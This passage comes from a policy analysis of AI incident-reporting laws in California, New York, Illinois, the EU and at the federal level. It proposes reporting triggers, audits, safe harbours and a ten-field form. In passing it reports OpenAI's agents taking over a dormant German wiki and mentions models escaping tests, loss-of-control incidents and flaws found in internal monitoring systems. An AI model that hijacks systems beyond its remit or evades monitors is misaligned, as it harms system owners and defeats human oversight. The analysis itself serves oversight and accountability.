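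Even the change Newsom requested would leave out most misuse by customers. His order mentions apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, but its instruction on incident reporting concerns loss of control. If legislators followed only that instruction, OpenAI would have to report another attack like the one in July, but Anthropic would still not have to report a covert platform that gave virologists access to Claude.

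### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York and Illinois laws shorten California's deadline but, as Fischer and Presta report, use essentially the same definition of an incident. The European duty has a broader one:

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Catastrophic harm, certain deaths or injuries, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
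| New York RAISE Act (from the beginning of 2027) | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 (from the beginning of 2027) | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
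| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents as the AI Act defines them | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office |

A 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but it would not have produced a report on the July attack if New York or Illinois officials had read the definition as California's did. Illinois also requires developers to have outside evaluations, which California leaves optional, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Outside evaluators might find a failure that the company had missed or judged too minor to report.

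The European list includes harms that count even if they affect one person or cost far less than $1 billion. If a criminal used a chatbot to disable a hospital, the developer might have to report it in Europe but not in California. Some published misuse cases could also come closer to the European threshold, such as the fake dating apps, whose users described serious illness and acute distress. A developer that learned the deception had seriously harmed someone's health might have to report it. Most propaganda, routine fraud and distillation cases would probably still not have to be reported, because a developer would have to connect them to a listed harm.

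European reports must also contain more. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must give the harm and its causes, the incident's start and end dates, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The AI Office can compare the incident dates with the report's date to see how much time passed between them, which can rarely be determined from threat reports.

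The code also calls for developers to track near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that a near miss can oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report. Developers submit Model Reports to the AI Office before releasing a model (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The office may therefore learn something about near misses even though developers do not have to report each one.

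OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the point unclear, since the attack caused no death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

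OpenAI also filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring. A Commission spokesman confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the company had met the Act's only deadline, to report without undue delay. Hennis doubts the event met the legal definition either. He suggests reading the definition narrowly would have looked bad for a company that had just promised to disclose more, and notes that under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

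Since August 2, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, although The Next Web counted only 36 people in the unit responsible. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation. By mid-October, the investigation also covered Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

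Neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish the reports they file. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, adds that EU rules do not require independent investigations or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another. The public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators.

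### Federal promises and proposals

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report incidents in which their models break out of tests. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised four layers of controls and audits. An auditor might find incidents that a company had not reported, but the accord is voluntary.

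In October the White House's AI task force went further, saying developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches and hacks to the federal government. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The task force's demand puts strong political pressure on developers because the government is a customer and potential regulator of these companies, but it creates no penalty for failing to disclose.

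SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal document does not have to require reports to California. If the office accepted one that didn't, a developer could satisfy SB 53's reporting requirement by reporting only to the federal government, and state officials would depend on federal ones to pass the information on.

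Congress could also end the state duties. According to CSIS, in March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would override state AI laws it considers cumbersome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so if the national law had no reporting duty of its own, state officials could be left with no mandatory incident reports.

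## Designing a reporting duty that yields information

Lowering SB 53's threshold would bring California more reports, but officials would not necessarily learn more from them. How much they learn would depend on what triggers a report, how developers count cases, how hard developers have to look for them, and whether anyone checks. Each of these choices can prevent a particular failure but also has a drawback.

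### What should trigger a report

A duty to report only actual harm produces few reports and few disputes about what qualifies, but the regulator learns of a danger only after it has harmed someone. To give earlier warning, the duty can also cover near misses, or even any detected attempt, such as a request for malware that the model refused.

Aviation shows the value of reporting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took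 over collecting the reports in 1976.

NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports. NASA warns against using them to estimate how common an error is, because reporting is voluntary.

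Removing names would protect AI developers much less, because there are few of them. The nearest equivalent to the pilot may be an investigator or safety researcher inside a company, who could report a near miss that the company had decided not to mention.

A reporting duty triggered by suspicion alone can lead to over-reporting, as American banks show. They must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting them. A bank can be fined heavily for missing a case but risks little by reporting too many, and the law protects it from lawsuits by the customers it reports. In 2004 AmSouth Bank agreed to pay $50 million over its failures to report. Banks and similar institutions filed about 288,000 reports in 2003 and about 523,000 in 2005, though fear of fines was probably not the only reason for the increase. By 2023 financial institutions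 of all kinds were filing about 4.6 million a year.

In 2011 the economist Előd Takáts compared excessive reporting by banks to crying wolf. If fines for failing to report are too high, banks report transactions they do not really suspect, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, surveyed 19 banks that had filed 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent. That figure understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators also search old ones. Congress's auditors surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that about 72 percent had used such reports in investigations.

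The same could happen with AI misuse. Suppose a developer's detectors raise 100,000 alerts, of which 500 concern dangerous activity, and a state agency can investigate 1,000 reports. If the developer sends only its 1,000 most suspicious cases, the agency can investigate them all and find the 400 that are dangerous. If fear of a fine makes the developer send 20,000 cases, 490 of them dangerous, and the agency picks 1,000 at random, it finds about 25 dangerous cases.

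A legislature could avoid this by requiring individual reports only for harms and near misses, and quarterly counts for everything else. It would have to define a near miss narrowly, for example as a case where the model gave substantial help towards a listed serious harm, or an AI agent broke into someone else's system. The espionage campaign of November 2025 would then need its own report, while the Burke Institute case would only be included in a quarterly count. Developers would still interpret "substantial" in their own favour, so someone would have to check a sample of the cases they had only counted.

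### Figures that a regulator can compare

Cal OES, the California emergency office that receives SB 53 reports, argues on its website that developers' voluntary reporting is not consistent enough and that the state needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But SB 53 does not set standard categories, so each company can choose its own, as Facebook did when it kept most complaints out of its official German count. A fixed list would prevent this, but it would become outdated. MITRE ATT&CK, for example, had no category for an AI model that chained techniques together. The list would therefore need an "other" category and a yearly revision, with reports using both old and new categories for a year so that regulators could still follow trends.

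Developers would also have to use the same unit of counting. The person in Bangladesh with 29 accounts could be counted as one actor, as 29 accounts or, if he ran two schemes, as two operations. A workable rule would be to count operations, meaning all activity under common control with a common aim, and to report the number of accounts separately.

Regulators need several denominators to interpret a count of misuse cases. The numbers of alerts, investigated cases and published cases would show how selective a threat report was. The amount of use on each model would show whether a model with few cases was safe or little used. A developer would also have to disclose how much of that use it could monitor. If it finds 50 operations while monitoring half of its traffic, it may have found far less than half of the misuse, because attackers have reason to prefer the unmonitored half.

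Denominators matter most when a duty first takes effect. *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Wagner, Akyildirim and colleagues, 2026) studied laws in 53 countries that made companies disclose environmental and social information. After the laws took effect, outside monitors detected significantly more misleading statements by companies, especially where scrutiny was stronger. The laws may have made misconduct easier to see without making it more common. A regulator should likewise expect reports of misuse to increase in the first year of an AI reporting law, even if misuse itself does not.

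No developer can list the cases it missed, but there are two ways to estimate how many there are. One uses outside tips. Suppose a developer finds 200 operations by itself, and outsiders send it tips about 50, including 20 it had already found. Its own systems had therefore caught 40 percent of the operations in the tips. If they caught the same share of all operations, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The developer and the outsiders together know of 230, so 270 remain undetected. The estimate is too low if the most careful attackers escape both the developer and the outsiders, which is likely. The method works only if the developer records tips about cases it already knew about.

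The other way is to stage misuse. Testers open accounts, imitate known kinds of attacker and record how many of the accounts the developer catches and how soon. This measures detection directly, but only for behaviour the testers think to imitate. It also costs money, and the testers have to avoid producing anything dangerous.

Time to detection needs a careful definition for a similar reason. Suppose a developer finds nine operations after two days each and misses ten others that have been running for 200 days. Its median time to detection is two days. If a better detector then finds the other ten, the median rises to 200 days, and a regulator that punished the higher figure would be punishing the developer for improving its detection. Developers should therefore report how they found each case as well as how long it had run, and the regulator should give more weight to times from staged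 tests, where it knows when the misuse began and how many cases there were.

### When it pays to report

Even a well-drafted duty may fail if a developer expects nobody to notice that it has kept quiet. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a party that has broken the law will come forward. It does so if reporting costs it no more than it can expect to lose by staying silent:

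reporting cost ≤ chance of being caught × penalty

In the model, the reporting cost is the fine for someone who confesses. A developer that reports a customer's misuse instead pays for staff time and lawyers, and risks a leak or questions from officials about its safeguards, but it still weighs reporting against the expected penalty for silence. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of being caught, that expected penalty is $100,000, so silence is cheaper if reporting costs more than that.

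Nobody knows the real chance that a violation would be caught, but it may well be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI laws, pointed out in November 2025 that SB 53 includes no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

A legislature can raise the chance of being caught, the penalty or both:

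| Rule | Chance of being caught | Penalty | A developer reports if its cost is no more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's maximum fine, weak checks | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| The same fine with audits | 40% | $1 million | $400,000 |
| A larger fine, weak checks | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |
| A larger fine with audits | 40% | $10 million | $4 million |

Auditors could draw a random sample of the cases that a developer had investigated but neither reported individually nor published. Suppose there are 1,000 such cases and the auditors read 100. If the developer has hidden one reportable case, they have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If it has hidden ten, they have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, and if it has hidden 20, about an 88 percent chance. Random audits are much better at exposing repeated concealment than a single lapse. They work only if investigators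 log every case when they open it, before anyone knows how much it might embarrass the developer.

The sample would also show how typical the published cases were. If the model had helped the attacker in 30 of the 100 cases, the share among all 1,000 would probably lie between 21 and 39 percent. But a sample of this size can miss rare cases. Even if it included no attempts to make a weapon, there could still be up to about 30 among the 1,000. The auditors should therefore read every case in the most dangerous categories and sample the rest.

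Kaplow and Shavell show that an agency can save money by examining only those who do not report. For AI, that means auditing developers most heavily when they report least for their size.

A safe harbour encourages developers to report by lowering the cost of reporting. Suppose a report would cost a developer $50,000 in staff time and reveal neglected safeguards, for which the state would fine it $1 million. The fine for failing to report is another $1 million. A developer that stayed silent would pay both fines if caught, so with a 10 percent chance of being caught, silence has an expected cost of $200,000. An honest report would cost $1.05 million, so the developer would have good reason to stay silent. If the state reduced the fine for neglected safeguards to $120,000 for developers that came forward, an honest report would cost $170,000, and the developer would do better to report.

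The state should not reduce that fine to zero. Without a reporting duty, neglect would cost the developer an expected $100,000, and complete immunity would remove that deterrent. The discount should also shrink as the chance of being caught rises, because a developer that expects auditors to find a case needs less encouragement to report it. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small, with only a modest reduction for people who came forward even when they had a good chance of escaping punishment.

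Very large fines would bring back the over-reporting seen with banks, because auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors examine 40 percent of cases and wrongly decide that 5 percent of the harmless ones should have been reported. With a $10 million fine, not reporting a harmless case has an expected cost of $200,000, so a developer that can file a report for $50,000 will file one. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost is only $20,000, so the developer won't file. More frequent audits with moderate fines would probably produce better information than rare audits with very large ones, though they would cost the state more.

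### The incentive not to look

A developer can also avoid reporting a case by not looking for it, and a duty to disclose what one knows makes this more attractive. The model of firms that may have no evidence shows why. When 75 percent of firms have evidence, a firm that doesn't look stays silent and receives the estimate for silent firms, 0.33. A firm that looks can publish a good result or hide a bad one, and receives about 0.56 on average. Looking is therefore worth 0.22 to the firm.

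Now suppose the law requires firms to disclose whatever they find, and they obey. Readers will conclude that a silent firm has not looked, and will rate it at the average, 0.5. A firm that looks must publish the result, which will also be 0.5 on average. On average it gains nothing by looking, so it will not look if doing so takes any money or effort.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this effect for firms that sell to consumers. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm still gains from knowing its product's risk because it can set a better price, but firms acquire less information than they would under voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society if the good news that firms discover and publish outweighs the bad news they hide.

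This does not mean that disclosure should be voluntary. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who may stay silent have too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable, but that buyers might need the freedom to stay silent. Ding cites Friehe and Schulte (2026) on how mandatory and voluntary disclosure rules affect the tests firms choose to run. If a disclosure law changes those tests, a regulator cannot simply compare results from before and after the law.

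These models omit some of the reasons AI developers have to look for misuse. Developers want to stop attackers who use stolen accounts, and they want to learn of cases before newspapers report them. These reasons are weakest for misuse such as romance scams, so a disclosure duty alone would be most likely to leave that kind of misuse undiscovered.

Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much information firms acquired, it should make them disclose all of it. For AI, this means combining a duty to report with a duty to monitor. But regulators rarely know enough to specify well what firms should look for. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers have to expose a mattress to a flame for a set period, but do not have to test whether its smoke is poisonous. A law that listed the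 detectors an AI developer must run would have similar gaps, which attackers would look for.

Regulators would do better to specify a few basic duties and then measure results. Developers would keep records for a minimum period, search for every category on the reporting form and submit to tests with staged misuse. A company that had stopped looking would catch few of the staged cases, whatever its written procedures. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) asks whether firms or regulators should investigate a product's harms. It notes that a firm can begin early but has to divert resources from innovation. With AI misuse, the developer must do most of the searching because it holds the records, but a regulator can run the tests.

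### Deadlines, recipients and publication

A deadline stops a developer from holding a case until publication suits it. But it also makes the first report less reliable, since investigators may not yet know who was responsible or what harm resulted. A law can address this by requiring a short alert within, say, 72 hours and a full report after 30 days. Under SB 53, as reproduced on the legal database CounselStack, a California developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it, so the state could be left with an early, mistaken account.

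When the reporting clock starts also matters. If it starts when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred, a slow investigation gives the developer more time to report. If it starts when an employee first reviews an alert, the developer has to hurry, but it may respond by reviewing fewer alerts. The form should record both dates so officials can see how long the developer took to decide.

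Who receives a report affects how candid it is. Pilots trusted NASA with safety reports because it could not punish them. An agency that can fine developers can compel them to answer, but their lawyers may write guarded answers. A technical body could receive reports of near misses and pass on to the regulator only the cases that met a legal test, but this would require another office and might cause delays.

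Immediate publication would have another drawback when the report concerns a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. In Ding's numerical example, if the law forced every developer with such a finding to publish it, a rival would always speed up. Each publication would on balance make an accident more likely, while a compulsory confidential report that the rival never saw would make an accident less likely. This reason for secrecy is weaker for ordinary misuse of models already on sale.

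Publication can also slow useful work. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some medical devices and released 6 million previously withheld reports of problems. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17 percent, mainly because firms reacted to what they learned about competitors' products. Some of the lost innovation may have been in devices that patients were better off without.

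Several proposals from 2026, mainly about models that developers use inside their own companies, address these problems by giving different readers different amounts of detail. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they find in such use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, but they largely decide what the summaries contain.

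*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes one standard for reports under the laws of California, New York and the EU. A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover misbehaviour by the model and misuse by employees, with evidence of means, motive and opportunity for each. The part about employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because it could guide a malicious insider. The annex would also compare how much the internal model and public models could help an insider. Threat reports usually lack this uplift comparison.

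*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends short public summaries and fuller disclosure to regulators or trusted third parties. Its questions for developers include how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It also recommends that developers update benchmark results with each major internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. As an example of what outside access can achieve, it cites an employee of the evaluator METR who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

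These proposals have not been tried in full, so there is little evidence of how much regulators would learn from them. Tiered disclosure does have wider support. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that progress depends partly on combining tiered disclosure with independent evaluation. One method it reviews, from cybersecurity, estimates risk from how often attacks occur, how vulnerable the target is and how much harm a successful attack does. For AI misuse, counts of attempts, staged tests and records of harm would give rough estimates of all three.

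California could begin without a new law. Singer and colleagues argue that early decisions, including how the state sorts incident information, will shape its management of AI risk for years. SB 53 requires the state's reporting system to include four items but does not limit it to those. The emergency office could arguably add optional questions now, although developers could decline to answer them until legislators made them compulsory.

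### Objections to a stronger duty

Attackers would benefit from knowing that a developer catches 60 percent of staged fraud but only 20 percent of staged malware. Regulators should therefore receive detection rates for each category, while the public gets a broader figure some months later. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's interpretation of the details, so the auditors should publish a statement on whether the public figures match the confidential ones.

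A reporting duty makes user privacy harder to protect. Auditors may read the conversations of users who turn out to be innocent, and a duty to monitor could lead developers to keep records that they now delete. To limit the intrusion, auditors can work on the developer's premises and read only cases that its staff have already opened, with names removed. Tests that use staged misuse protect privacy better, because they involve no real users. A law could also allow zero-data-retention services if developers disclosed how much of their traffic went unmonitored as a result.

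Developers may object that usage figures are trade secrets. They could give regulators exact numbers and publish ranges, or publish cases per million conversations without the total number of conversations. This objection is much weaker for time to detection or the share of cases that came from outside tips, because those figures reveal little about how a model works or how well it sells.

A reporting system that costs $500,000 a year would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 5 percent if it earns $10 million. SB 53 already distinguishes between larger and smaller companies, and a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill noted that developers who met only the computing threshold would have lighter transparency duties. The law may cover too few companies to inform officials about misuse in general. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026)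 found that on January 26 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, though others may have passed it without announcing it. Smaller developers could report only harms and near misses, and start giving the quarterly figures once their models reached a certain number of users, although some misuse would move to the exempt companies.

The most serious objection is that a legal duty could end the candour of voluntary reports. Anthropic's account of the dating apps included the failures of its own model, and a company that feared a fine might have left them out. Signatories of the EU's disinformation code became more cautious as it gained legal force. But aviation has combined compulsory accident reports with voluntary confidential ones for 50 years, so the two can coexist. The law could reduce the risk by stating that a developer's public account of a case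 will not by itself lead to a penalty if the developer has already reported the same facts to the regulator. Some candour would probably still be lost, but officials would get figures that no company now publishes.

### A specimen form

The form below has ten fields. Developers would complete the first seven for each harm or near miss, and for any other case that auditors select. They would complete the last three every quarter.

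| Field | What the developer enters | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Category and size | A category from the fixed list, with the number of operations and accounts | Whether cases from different developers or years are comparable |
| 2. Outcome | Harm, near miss or stopped attempt, with the evidence and confidence in it | How serious the misuse was, and how much of that is established |
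| 3. Dates | First misuse, first alert, first staff review, decision to report, and ban | How long the misuse ran and where the delay arose |
| 4. Source | Own detector, employee, outside tip or victim, including tips about known cases | How much the developer's own systems miss |
| 5. Model and access | Which model, and whether through an ordinary account, stolen key or unmonitored service | Which models and routes attackers succeed with |
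| 6. Model's response | Refused, partly helped or fully helped, and whether rephrasing changed the result | How often safeguards fail once someone tries to get around them |
| 7. Uplift | What the actor could do without AI, and with other available models | Whether stricter rules for this developer would reduce the harm |
| 8. Case totals | Alerts, investigations, bans, bans reversed on appeal, and published cases, by category | How selective the public report is, and part of the cost to innocent users |
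| 9. Search effort | Use of each model, share monitored, categories searched and when each search began | Whether an absence of cases means an absence of misuse |
| 10. Staged tests | Number of staged operations, number caught and time taken, certified by the tester | The detection rate, and from it a rough total for real misuse |

With this form, a regulator could distinguish the two hypothetical developers that each detected 100 operations and published 10. Suppose testers staged 100 operations on each company's models, and the first company caught 10 while the second caught 50. Dividing the 100 real operations each detected by its detection rate gives a total of about 1,000 for the first company and 200 for the second. Allowing for chance in the tests, the ranges are roughly 600 to 1,800 and 170 to 250, which do not overlap. The estimates would be wrong if real attackers were much harder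 to catch than the testers, but the regulator would get some warning of that from the sources in field 4.
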